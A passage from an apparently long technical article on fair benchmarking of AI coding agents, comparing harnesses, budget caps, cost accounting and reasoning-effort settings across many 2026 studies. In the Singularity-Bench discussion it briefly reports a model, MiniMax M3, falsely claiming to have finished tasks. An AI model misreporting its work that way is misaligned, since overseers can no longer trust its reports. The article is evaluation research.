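|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all tasks | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5, all tasks | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |
| Opus 4.8, repository tasks | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 | −17.2 to −0.8 |
| Opus 4.8, contest tasks | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 | +2.6 to +44.7 |
| GPT-5.5, repository tasks | 41.8% | 40.2% | +1.6 | −5.7 to +9.0 |
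| GPT-5.5, contest tasks | 100% | 100% | 0 | n/a |

On average, neither model does clearly better in its native harness, although the intervals include effects of several points. The average for Opus combines a loss on repository tasks with a large gain on contest tasks. If that split is real, which model wins on repository tasks depends on whether the comparison uses native harnesses or a shared one. GPT-5.5 leads by 4 points on these tasks when both models run in their native harnesses, and Opus leads by 6.5 when both run in deepagents.

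The split needs a new test, because Arjmandi chose it after seeing the results and only 19 tasks are contest problems. The pool is also unusual in that it includes 24 tasks chosen because the two native agents had disagreed on them in an earlier run. Conditions weren't fully equal either, since Codex had half as much memory as the other setups and deepagents reached the 20-minute limit much more often.

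Other tests of current models also find that models gain little or no consistent advantage from their developer's own harness. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash once in DeepSeek's command-line harness, where it passed 21 of their 45 hard tasks, compared with 19 to 23 in the three general harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5 had no lead in Claude Code on those tasks, and its lead of about 2 points on the larger task set could be chance. Runta, a company that sells computing environments for agents, ran Kimi K3 on 30 tasks in several harnesses. It passed 17 in Kimi Code, its developer's harness, 19 in Claude Code and 20 in Codex. A three-task difference is too small to show that Codex suits Kimi K3 better, but the result doesn't support the idea that the model needs Kimi Code.

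DeepSeek's tests of V4.1-Flash show that the size of a model's home advantage depends on which other harness its own is compared with. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, with eight attempts per task, the model scored 72.6% in the simplest mode of DeepSeek's harness, 74.2% in mini-SWE-agent and 65.5% in OpenCode. Its home advantage was therefore −1.6 points against mini-SWE-agent and +7.1 against OpenCode. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, by contrast, OpenCode did better than mini-SWE-agent.

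*Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) reports much larger differences. It ran four GPT models in Codex and in three research harnesses on 16 machine-learning tasks. Every model scored lower in every research harness than in Codex, by 6.3 to 68.8 points. Each pairing was run only once, so the smallest gap, which is a single task, could be chance, but the largest is 11 tasks and unlikely to be. The paper attributes the gaps to the fit between the GPT models and their native harness, but Codex may simply be a better harness for this work. Separating the two explanations would require running another developer's models in the same four harnesses.

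Two models from one developer can also differ in how much they gain from that developer's harness. On 26 Harness-Bench tasks involving images and other media, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Terra scored 70.5 in Codex and 58.0 in Claude Code, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.8 and 68.4. Each result comes from one run, so the contrast may be partly luck. Still, a tester shouldn't assume that one GPT model's gain applies to another.

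### Neutral harnesses and open models in Claude Code

A harness can favour some models even if no model developer owns it. Its programmers test it with particular models and fix the faults they find, so faults that only other models would trigger can remain.

In one *Singularity-Bench* (2026) task, AI agents write a coding harness, and several models then drive it. With GLM 5.3 as the driver, a harness written by GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.435 and one written by a DeepSeek model scored 0.094. With MiniMax M3 as the driver, Sol's harness scored 0.072 and DeepSeek's scored 0.366. When a tool call was cut off, DeepSeek's harness copied the invalid call back into the conversation, and the provider then rejected every later request. The main problem with Sol's harness was that it accepted MiniMax's false claims to have finished. A tester who tried either harness with only one of these drivers could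 easily have missed its fault.

Some benchmarks, including GameXpert-Bench, use Claude Code as the shared harness. An open-weight model in Claude Code works from Anthropic's prompt and tool definitions, usually through a compatibility layer, and runs under limits that Anthropic chose for Claude. In Thangarajah and colleagues' tests, two open models at first failed completely in Claude Code because its fixed context limit conflicted with the context length they were trained for. After a workaround, one of them scored as well in Claude Code as in OpenHands.

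Judging by Liu and Han's results, most current open-weight models seem to work well in Claude Code. Comparing them with Claude there is a problem, because only Claude is running in its own developer's harness. A lead for Claude in Claude Code is useful information for someone who already uses that harness. Before concluding that Claude is the stronger model, a tester should check that the lead holds in a harness from neither developer.

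The choice can also affect the order of open models. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, had three models speed up applications made of many connected services. They ran every model in three harnesses, three times each, on 65 tasks. Scores give the share of the lost speed that the agent recovered:

| Model | OpenCode | OpenHands | Claude Code |
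|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 40.2 | 42.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 31.8 | 39.2 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4 | 29.8 | 23.4 |

GLM leads Qwen by 8.4 points in OpenCode and trails it by 1.1 in Claude Code. GLM's three runs in OpenCode ranged from 34.8 to 46.6, so chance could explain the reversal. DeepSeek's last place is more convincing because it holds in all three harnesses, which only a crossed design, with every model run in every harness, could have shown.

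### Developers' scores and independent scores

Developers usually publish scores from a harness they chose, while independent testers often use a shared one. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) points out two large discrepancies on SWE-bench Verified. Mistral reports 68% for Devstral Small 2, but the SWE-bench leaderboard lists it at 56.4% in mini-SWE-agent. OpenAI reports 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b, but the leaderboard lists it at 26%.

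Mavrin found two likely causes for the gpt-oss gap. In the leaderboard's logs, the model called a tool named `apply_patch` 860 times, although the harness hadn't defined one. OpenAI had evidently trained the model to edit files with that tool. OpenAI had also trained it on a message format called Harmony, which most serving software converts to a more common format, and the conversion may distort the model's output.

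To identify the other tools that gpt-oss expected, Mavrin gave the smaller gpt-oss-20b no tool definitions and recorded which tools it tried to call. He then built a harness with those tools and the original message format. With this harness, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% at high reasoning effort, against OpenAI's 60.7%, and 53.3% at medium effort, against 53.2%.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's figures for the smaller model are genuine and depend on a suitable harness. It is weaker evidence about the 36-point gap for gpt-oss-120b, because Mavrin didn't rerun that model. He also changed the tools and the message format together, so their separate effects are unknown. At high effort, he retried any attempt that overflowed the context window until the agent finished, which a plain leaderboard run might not allow. Mavrin doesn't report the leaderboard run's effort setting, but the smaller model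 loses only 7 points between high and medium effort, so a medium setting alone probably wouldn't explain a 36-point drop.

The 11.6-point Devstral gap is harder to interpret. Mavrin attributes it to the harness but reports no experiment with the model. Differences in limits, sampling settings or servers could also have contributed.

Closed models show the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues report in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in the open-source SWE-agent and 72 to 75% in the harness of its developer, xAI. Comparing a developer's score for a closed model with a leaderboard score for an open one can therefore add ten points or more to the gap between them.

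Even a comparison within one table can depend on the harness. In DeepSeek's report, V4.1-Flash scores 74.2% on DeepSWE, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 74.0%. V4.1-Flash got that score with mini-SWE-agent, in line with the benchmark's official setup. In Claude Code it scored 69.8%, which would put it 4.2 points behind Opus 5.

### The case for disclosure

Zhang and colleagues argue that testers should not compare models on long agent tasks without disclosing the harness. They accept two designs. The first runs every model in one fixed, fully specified harness. The second is a crossed design that runs at least two models in each of at least two harnesses, keeping the tasks, environment and stopping rules constant.

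They also propose a Harness Card to accompany every score. It would list the running environment, budgets, tools, retry rules and agent permissions, and describe how the harness manages context, what it logs and how it checks the work. They don't want everyone to adopt the same harness, because any standard harness would suit some models better than others, and locking it would hide real improvements in harness design.

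Their own crossed experiment used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each pairing. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved one added context compression and retries, and the full one also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
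| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each model comes first in one harness. There are nine ways to compare a pair of models across a pair of harnesses, and the models' order reversed in six of them. Three equally good models would produce four or five reversals by chance, so six is not strong evidence against ranking models in a single harness. The gaps between models in the table are at most 5 points, which is small for 100 tasks.

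Zhang and colleagues also found that the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance in scores as the model. They chose three models with similar leaderboard scores and designed three harnesses to differ, so a high ratio was likely. In other crossed comparisons, scores varied more between models than between harnesses. Liu and Han cite a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, where scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed.

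The argument for disclosing which harness each model used holds even if the harness matters less than the model. A 5-point harness effect is enough to reverse many published rankings, and readers can't suspect one if they don't know that the harnesses differed. But a reader who learns that one model ran in Codex and another in mini-SWE-agent still can't correct the scores, because they don't know how many points the difference in harness accounts for.

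### Choosing a design

| Question | Design |
|---|---|
| Which model should I run in the harness I already use? | Shared, using that harness |
| Which complete product works best? | Native, or the best available pairing |
| Is one model stronger in general? | Crossed, including a harness from neither developer |

*Coding Agent Benchmarks*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, is a ranking of the second kind. It scores each combination of agent, model and settings as a separate entry. Its index gives equal weight to three benchmarks, which cover software engineering, terminal work and questions about a codebase, with three attempts at every task. A separate section compares harnesses. An earlier Korean edition of the page, *코딩 에이전트 벤치마크*, describes such a comparison, with Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Scoring combinations is a sensible way to help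 buyers, but the main ranking can't show how much of a lead comes from the model unless the two entries share an agent and settings.

Sometimes equal tuning effort matters more than equal software. If an engineer spends weeks tuning a harness to one model and then runs a second model in it, both models use the same code, but only the first has benefited from the tuning. Zhang and colleagues cite a case where a harness tuned for one model scored lower when paired with another. Effort can also be unequal when each model has its own harness. A closed model's native harness may contain years of its developer's work, while the open model gets an afternoon of setup.

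Equal setup effort is the better standard for measuring how well each model can perform once someone has set it up properly. The tester could allow the same number of engineering hours and practice runs for each model, and let engineers change the prompt, tool names and message format. The practice tasks must be separate from the benchmark, and the setup must stay fixed once scoring begins. This takes more work than using one harness, and hours are only a rough measure of effort because a skilled engineer may get more done in the same time.

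The extra work is most worthwhile for small models and for models trained in a single harness, which can score tens of points lower in a harness that doesn't suit them. For strong models, running two well-made harnesses unmodified takes less work, and if the gap between the models is about the same in both, further tuning is unlikely to change which model leads.

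## Execution budgets: steps, tokens, time and money

Even in a well-chosen harness, an agent can fail a task because it runs out of budget. Budgets can cap steps, tokens, time or money, and agents use these at very different rates. For example, two agents that take the same number of steps can use very different amounts of text, time and money. The choice of cap can therefore decide which agent wins, even when every agent gets the same one.

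### The success curve

Take one agent, a set of N tasks and one kind of budget, such as tokens. The success curve S(b) is the share of tasks that the agent solves within budget b:

S(b) = (number of tasks solved using at most b) / N

The curve of pass rate against budget rises or stays flat, and an ordinary benchmark score is a single point on it. In *OpenCollab*, Hsu, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured three points for a team of cooperating agents on 36 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The team passed 44.4% of the tasks with 0.5 million tokens per agent role, 69.4% with 2 million and 75.0% with 4 million.

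When two agents' curves of solve rate against token budget cross, their ranking depends on the budget. Suppose agent A solves 50% of tasks within 1 million tokens and 60% within 5 million, while agent B solves 35% and 70%. If the curves cross once, at 3 million tokens, A wins under any lower cap and B wins under any higher one. Both results are correct, but a reader who sees only one may conclude that the winner is better in general.

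Liu and Han show that a tight token cap can separate agents that otherwise score about the same. Without a cap, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed about 83% of their larger task set in each of the three harnesses. They then recalculated the scores, counting a trial as failed if it used more than about 7,900 output tokens, the median across the three harnesses. Pass rates fell to 53.5% in Claude Code, 49.2% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. mini-SWE-agent lost the most because its median trial used 9,900 output tokens, compared with 6,400 in Claude Code.

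| Cap on | What it equalises | Which agents it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Calls to the model | Agents that take many small steps |
| Tokens | Text read or written | Agents with long reasoning or long system prompts, and models whose tokenizers split text into more pieces |
| Time | Waiting time | Agents on slow servers |
| Money | The bill | Expensive models, and agents that get few cache discounts |
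| A single reply | Maximum length of one reply | Models that reason at length before acting |

### Step caps

A step cap is easy to apply and doesn't depend on server speed. But one step might read a single file, while another runs a script that searches the project, edits three files and starts the tests. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took an average of 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent, 104 in Claude Code and 88 in OpenCode. A cap of 100 would probably have hurt mini-SWE-agent most, even though mini-SWE-agent passed about as many tasks as the others. The actual cap of 300 ended almost no trials. It counted only steps in the main conversation and excluded calls by subagents, which are helpers that the main agent can start.

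A study of the security benchmark CTI-REALM shows how much a low cap can matter. In each of the benchmark's 50 tasks, an agent reads a report about a cyberattack, searches system logs and writes a query to detect the attack. The agent is normally allowed 70 messages, and if it uses them all before submitting, it gets zero for the whole task, even for stages it has completed.

*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 open-weight and 7 closed models in one harness. With a limit of 70 messages, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran out on 12 tasks. With a limit of 250, it never ran out, and its average reward rose from 0.51 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only GLM-5.3-Flash, also open-weight, gained more.

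Relaxing the message limit also changed the leader. At the 70-message limit, Kimi K3 came first with 0.69, only 0.01 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. With the limit relaxed, GLM-5.3-Flash came first with 0.74, and the best closed model, Grok 4.6, scored 0.71. Garg and colleagues sensibly treat the leading models as tied, since another run of GLM-5.3-Flash, with 300 messages for every task, scored 0.70.

The 0.74 may also be slightly generous. It comes from a run with a limit of 150 messages per task, after which only the two tasks that hit the limit were repeated, with a limit of 300. Each repeat gave the agent a fresh attempt as well as more messages, and a fresh attempt can go very differently. GLM-5.3-Flash had earlier used up 250 messages on two tasks, then finished the same tasks in 91 and 60. Repeating only the attempts that ran out therefore gives an agent a second chance where it had bad luck.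 With two tasks out of 50, this can add at most 0.04. The DeepSeek comparison doesn't have this problem, because it uses complete runs at both limits.

### Token caps

A token cap seems to measure the amount of work more directly, but the harness resends the whole conversation with every step, so the agent reads the same text many times. If the first call contains P tokens and each step adds g tokens to the history, the total input after n steps is

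nP + g · n(n − 1)/2

The first term is the opening prompt, sent n times. The second is the growing history. Liu and Han measured both numbers for GLM-5.3-Flash on their 45 hard tasks:

| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call, P (tokens) | 17,134 | 1,382 | 7,579 |
| Growth per step, g (tokens) | 937 | 648 | 681 |
| Steps within 1 million input tokens | 31 | 53 | 44 |
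| Average steps per trial | 88 | 80 | 55 |
| Average cost per trial, two runs (yuan) | 1.81, 2.09 | 0.97, 1.06 | 0.56, 0.52 |

The third row follows from the formula. In Claude Code, 31 steps use 31 × 17,134 + 937 × 465, or about 967,000 tokens, and one more step would exceed a million. With the same model and token budget, mini-SWE-agent can take 53 steps, or 71% more.

Doubling the budget doesn't double the number of steps, because later steps use more tokens than earlier ones. Two million tokens would allow 49 steps in Claude Code and 76 in mini-SWE-agent. The formula leaves out compaction, which wouldn't normally happen this early. Claude Code compacted GLM's history at a median of 168,000 tokens, and after 31 steps the history is about 45,000 tokens long.

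A cap on output tokens doesn't penalize an agent for a long system prompt, but it restricts models that reason at length more than others. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also differ. On CTI-REALM, the visible output of 19 models contained between 3.6 and 4.2 characters per token. This comparison is rough because the models wrote different text, but a token cap could easily allow one model about 15% more text than another.

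The cap also needs software that can enforce it. Hsu and colleagues found no way to set a budget in Codex or in DeepSeek's harness, and only partial support in Claude Code, OpenHands and SWE-agent. Their system estimates the size of each call in advance and stops the agent if the call would exceed the budget. Checking only after each call lets an agent overshoot, and a single call late in a long conversation can contain more than 100,000 tokens.

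### Money and cached input

Providers charge less for input that their servers have recently processed and stored in a cache. The cost of a trial is therefore

new input × input price + cache writes × write price + cache reads × read price + output × output price

Cached input accounts for most of the cost of many trials, because each step repeats nearly everything from the last one. In Arjmandi's study, cache reads made up 58% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's harness, output 25% and cache writes 17%.

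In Liu and Han's study, the most expensive harness cost between 1.03 and 4.0 times as much per trial as the cheapest, depending on the model and task set. The ratio was lowest for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set and highest for GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks. The differences come from the size of the opening prompt, the growth of the history and the number of steps. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent took a similar number of steps, but Claude Code sent about 75,000 tokens per step, compared with 46,000 for mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode was cheapest mainly because it took the fewest steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent cost slightly more than Claude Code because its many extra steps outweighed the savings from its short prompt.

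The cache discount also varies. GLM-5.3-Flash's vendor charges 29% of the normal input price for a cache read, and DeepSeek charges 3%. Swapping the two price lists didn't change the order of the harnesses in these tests, but an agent's share of cached input can change it. Hsu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Pro and recorded these averages per task:

| Harness | Total tokens | Share of cache hits | Cost |
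|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 4.2 million | 37% | $0.90 |
| Codex | 7.3 million | 90% | $0.73 |
| Claude Code | 9.4 million | 13% | $2.54 |

Codex used 76% more tokens than mini-SWE-agent but cost less, so a token cap would favour mini-SWE-agent and a money cap would favour Codex. Claude Code's cache share was 91% with this model on DeepSWE, so its low share here isn't inherent in the pairing. A tester who sees a share as low as 13% should check for a connection fault before attributing the cost to the harness.

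Token records can also be misleading because some software includes cached tokens in the input count and some leaves them out. Arjmandi's system counted cached tokens twice for deepagents. If a call had 1,000 input tokens, including 900 cache reads and 50 cache writes, the system recorded 1,950. Together with a second pricing error, this overstated the costs of most deepagents setups by a factor of about five to eight.

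After correction, Opus 4.8 cost $5.07 per solved task in deepagents and $3.10 in Anthropic's harness at list prices. It is uncertain which harness cost more, because 58 runs on the Anthropic account left no usage record. If all the unexplained spending were assigned to one harness or the other, the ratio of deepagents' cost to that of Anthropic's harness could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.3.

The inflated figures also counted toward a spending limit for the whole study, and that limit stopped the main experiment partway through. The pass rates of the four Claude and GPT setups were then about 5 points higher than their final values. Arjmandi suggests that the stop had cut off slower runs. Anyone who runs out of money should therefore finish the remaining trials before publishing, or at least not compute a score from the trials that finished first.

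A money cap will often favour an open-weight model. On CTI-REALM, GLM-5.3-Flash produced 1.5 times as many output tokens as Claude Opus 5, but its 50 tasks cost $2 in total, against $50 for Opus. A cap of 50 cents per task would leave GLM-5.3-Flash plenty of room and cut off many of Opus's trials. But an open model can also cost more than a closed one. The open Kimi K3 cost $32, while the closed GPT-5.6 Terra cost about $3. Terra's true cost is higher, because Garg and colleagues found no published price for its cache reads and counted them as free.

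Models that testers run on their own machines have no list price. Liu and Han give token counts but no costs for the two Qwen models they served themselves. A money cap for such a model needs an agreed hourly price for the hardware and an assumption about how many trials share it.

### Time caps

In *Vibe Code Bench*, Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) gave every model up to five hours to build each web application. They chose a time limit because real projects have deadlines and some harnesses don't count steps. GLM-5 averaged 224 minutes and $40 per application, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 21 minutes and $9. Opus passed 57.6% of the tests and GLM-5 passed 23.4%, so GLM-5's lower score doesn't come from having less time to work. But a two-hour cap would have interrupted much of GLM-5's work and probably very little of Opus's.

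How much an agent can do within a time cap depends partly on factors that have little to do with the model, such as the server's speed, the number of trials running at once and the harness. On Liu and Han's server, steps with the Qwen models took about twice as long in Claude Code as in the other harnesses, because Claude Code used the server's cache less effectively. Liu and Han therefore generally gave Claude Code twice as much time.

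In their harness comparison, Dan and colleagues instead reran any attempt that reached the 50-minute limit without a passing patch, with fewer trials in parallel, and counted the second result. This reduces the penalty from a crowded server, but like the partial repeats on CTI-REALM, it gives slow agents an extra chance.

Reaching a time cap doesn't prove that the cap caused the failure. On the hard tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode had 96 minutes and Claude Code had 10 hours. Twelve OpenCode trials over two runs reached the 96-minute limit. When Liu and Han reran OpenCode with 10 hours, no trials reached the limit, but it still passed only 32 of 89, up from 31.

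### Caps on a single reply

An agent can fail a trial because one reply is too long, even with much of its total budget left. OpenCode limited each reply to 32,000 tokens. On Liu and Han's larger task set, 34 OpenCode trials with Qwen3.8-27B ended on a cut-off reply, and all but one failed. In 32 of the 34, the agent hadn't changed any files. The replies were cut off while the model was still reasoning, after a median of only 11 steps.

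Claude Code hit its own reply limit in 52 trials with the same model, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one trial ended at the limit. mini-SWE-agent never reached the limit.

Liu and Han then tested two remedies in OpenCode:

- They added Claude Code's prompt to continue and retried 41 tasks that had failed this way. Over two trials per task, the pass rate was 63.4% with the prompt and 58.5% without it, which could easily be chance.
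- They raised the reply limit to 131,000 tokens for 73 affected tasks. Over two runs, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This suggests that the cap costs some tasks, but the result isn't statistically significant (p = 0.076).

All 41 tasks had failed the first time, but 58.5% of the new attempts passed with no change, so hitting the cap is partly bad luck. Thirteen extra passes over two runs amount to about 1.5 points per run on the full set of 445 tasks. OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points on this model, so the cap probably explains only part of the gap. However, the 1.5 points may be too low, because other tasks could hit the cap in a new run.

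For a fair comparison, the reply limit should be high enough that hardly any replies reach it, and every harness should handle a cut-off reply the same way. This matters most for models that reason at length, and how long a model reasons often depends on its effort setting.

### Telling the agent its budget

An agent that knows its budget might plan better, so telling only one agent could be unfair. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of stating the budget against a placebo. Its main experiment ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 136 small repair tasks, four times per task in each condition. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts at a repair. One version of the prompt stated the budget. Another, the placebo, contained a sentence of similar length that said only that the task was part of a batch of automated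 evaluations.

| Condition | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No tight cap, no added sentence | 73.5% |
| No tight cap, budget sentence | 76.5% |
| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5% |
| Cap, placebo sentence | 60.7% |
| Cap, budget sentence | 57.9% |

The cap lowered the score by 20 points. Compared with adding no sentence, adding one that stated the cap raised the score by 4.4 points, and adding an irrelevant sentence raised it by 7.2. Stating the cap therefore did 2.8 points worse than the irrelevant sentence, with a 95% interval from −6.2 to +0.7. Under a tighter cap, it did 4.2 points worse (−8.1 to −0.2). A countdown after every turn made no clear difference.

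Given these results, disclosing the budget is unlikely to help this kind of agent much. The results may not apply to a strong agent working on a large project. The model here submitted a complete program at each turn and learned only how many tests had passed, so it had little to plan. An agent that can choose between exploring more code and finishing a patch has more reason to know its budget.

Hsu and colleagues provide limited evidence from larger tasks. Stating a budget of 2 million tokens per role made their agents divide the work as intended in 75% of runs, up from 47%. But the agents passed 25 of 36 tasks, down from 27.

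A tester should tell either all agents or none about their budgets, using the same words for each. The rest of the prompt needs the same care, since an irrelevant sentence made a 7-point difference in Nabi and colleagues' experiment.

### Scoring a trial at the limit

When an agent reaches a cap, the tester can grade the files as they stand or count the trial as a failure. CTI-REALM in effect counts it as a failure, while SWE-agent submits whatever edits exist when the money runs out.

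Arjmandi's original plan counted timeouts as failures, but the grader instead tested the patch present after 20 minutes. Of 81 runs stopped at the limit, 22 had a passing patch. They were very unevenly spread:

| Model and harness | Stopped at the limit | Already had a passing patch |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, Anthropic's harness | 1 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8, deepagents | 32 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 0 | 0 |
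| GPT-5.5, deepagents | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, deepagents | 12 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, deepagents | 29 | 5 |

Arjmandi's scoring rule allowed runs that timed out to count as passes. Under that rule, Opus scored 50.0% in deepagents and 48.8% in Anthropic's harness. Counting timeouts as failures would remove 11 of the 80 passes in deepagents and lower its score to about 43%. Anthropic's harness would then lead by almost 6 points instead of trailing by about 1.

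The rule matters just as much on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Dan and colleagues report that 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs reached the 50-minute limit and that 65 of them still passed. Without those 65 passes, its score would fall from 94.9% to about 85%, below Haiku 5.5, the lowest-ranked system at 87.2%. Other systems may also have passed tasks at the limit, so this calculation doesn't give a corrected ranking.

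Grading the work an agent has done when time runs out is the better default for comparing models, because a correct patch is useful even if the agent was still rerunning tests. But customers also care whether an agent stops when it has finished, especially when each extra minute costs money. Evaluations should therefore report separately the share of trials that end without outside intervention.

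### Reporting the whole curve

The most useful approach is to run every agent with a generous cap and work out the results for smaller caps afterwards. After each step, the tester saves the current patch and records the time, the cost and the numbers of new, cached and output tokens. Grading the saved patches then shows how many tasks each agent would have solved under any smaller cap on steps, tokens, time or money, without any more calls to the model.

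These curves differ slightly from S(b) as defined above because they give credit for unfinished work. They can also dip, since an agent sometimes breaks a patch that already works. Liu and Han's recalculation counted every trial that exceeded the budget as a failure, so scoring saved patches instead would probably have given higher scores at 7,900 output tokens.

The method assumes that an agent would have worked the same way under a smaller cap. This is reasonable if the model isn't shown the limit and the harness behaves the same until the limit is reached. If the harness shows the model its remaining budget or compacts the history earlier under a small cap, the tester has to run the smaller budgets separately.

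If one agent's curve is clearly higher at every budget, the choice of cap doesn't affect the ranking. If the curves cross, the report should give the budget at which they do, because readers with smaller budgets may want a different agent from readers with larger ones.

A tester who has room for only one score should use practice tasks to choose a cap high enough that few trials reach it, then publish the share of each agent's trials that did. Those shares limit how much the cap can affect the comparison. If 3% of one agent's trials and 1% of the other's reached the cap, letting those trials continue could change the gap between their scores by at most 4 percentage points.

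## Reasoning-effort settings

Two agents with the same budget can still reason for very different lengths of time, partly because of their effort settings. Developers implement these settings differently, so "high" can mean much more reasoning in one model than in another. More reasoning also doesn't reliably raise the score.

### What the setting changes

A reasoning model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers or calls a tool, and providers usually bill this text as output. The effort setting makes the reasoning longer or shorter. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, collect what several developers have disclosed about how they achieve this:

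- OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in the system prompt.
- Qwen3 has a thinking budget, and the software interrupts the model's reasoning when the budget runs out.
- DeepSeek trained specialist versions of V4 with different penalties for length, then trained one model to imitate them.
- Moonshot penalized Kimi K3 during training for exceeding a token budget on each problem. In agent tasks, the text of tool calls counted towards the budget.
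- Thinking Machines trained Inkling with effort as a continuous number and a cost for every token.

All five are open-weight models. Developers of closed models disclose less, so outsiders often can't tell what their effort labels control. The disclosed methods also differ, since an interruption sets a hard limit on reasoning length, while a length penalty only makes long reasoning less likely.

In a coding agent, effort also changes how many actions the model takes. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compared effort levels on 110 repair tasks in the same harness. GPT-5.5 took an average of 24 tool actions at medium and 43 at xhigh (extra high). Claude Opus 4.8 took 31 at low and 54 at xhigh, and more than half of the extra actions were searching and reading. Opus 4.8 also inspected its changes after the last edit in 67% of trials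 at xhigh, up from 13% at low. A step cap that rarely affects an agent at low effort may therefore stop it often at xhigh.

The extra actions make high effort expensive even on easy tasks. Sun and colleagues found that, on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, going from low to xhigh raised the average number of model calls from 15 to 28 and the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24.

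### Labels, defaults and ignored settings

Models at the same effort setting can write very different amounts. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents run simulated science experiments with a robot arm, tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort. Astra wrote 31,000 output tokens per run and Opus wrote 151,000. Opus made more tool calls, but it also wrote about 2.6 times as many tokens per call (83 versus 32). At high effort, output ranged from about 97 tokens per call for GLM-5.3-Flash to 214 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Tokenizers differ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain gaps this large.

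The available settings also differ. GLM-5.2 offers "none", "high" and "max", and Kimi K3 offers "low", "high" and "max", so neither has a "medium" to compare with GPT-5.6's. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a numeric effort setting. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) reports that raising it from 25 to 100 increases the model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and uses about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

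A tester who leaves the setting blank gets the developer's default. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) checked the documentation and raw responses of several closed models in July 2026. The GPT-5.6 models default to medium effort, while Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 default to high. Anthropic also has a separate switch for thinking, and its documented default varies by model. Fable 5 always has thinking on, and Sonnet 5 adapts its thinking to the task. Opus 4.8 has thinking off unless the user enables it, so it can run at high effort without thinking.

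Moon also compared Sonnet 5 explicitly set to "high" with Sonnet 5 left at its default, which should be the same setting. Each version made 150 calls on 30 competition mathematics problems. Accuracy was 92.7% with the explicit setting and 91.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explicit version cost 15% more per call, which is less likely to be due to chance. But Moon always queued the explicit call first, so the order or a brief change in the service could explain the extra cost.

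Some servers accept an effort setting but ignore it, as vLLM's Anthropic-compatible interface did with the Qwen models in Liu and Han's study. If Liu and Han had requested low effort, the models would have run at the default effort, and the results could have been wrongly reported as low-effort.

A tester can catch this in two simple ways. Some services, including OpenAI's, return the effort level they applied, which the tester can log. The tester can also run a few hard tasks at the lowest and highest settings and compare the number of output tokens. The tasks need to be hard because a model that adapts its thinking may not think about easy ones at any setting. On an easy question, Moon got zero thinking tokens from Sonnet 5 and couldn't tell whether thinking was off or the model had skipped it.

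### Models with only an on/off switch

Some open-weight models, such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, only let the user turn thinking on or off. Neither option corresponds to a closed model's medium effort setting. With thinking on, the open-weight model might produce more reasoning than the closed model does at high effort or less than it does at low effort, and the tester has to count tokens to find out.

Turning reasoning off also doesn't always produce the lowest score. Reasoning usually helps on single questions. Wei et al. report that a small Qwen3 model scored 55.9 on graduate-level science questions with reasoning on and 41.7 with it off. Agents are less predictable because they can make up for missing reasoning with more actions. Sun and colleagues ran eight models on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with one attempt per task. Inkling passed 42.7% of tasks with reasoning off, 31.5%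 at low and 37.1% at max. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 75.3% with reasoning off, the same as at xhigh and 18 points more than at low.

Turning reasoning off can cost more than leaving it on. On agent tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. It cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off, mainly because each call sent the growing conversation again.

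### When more effort helps

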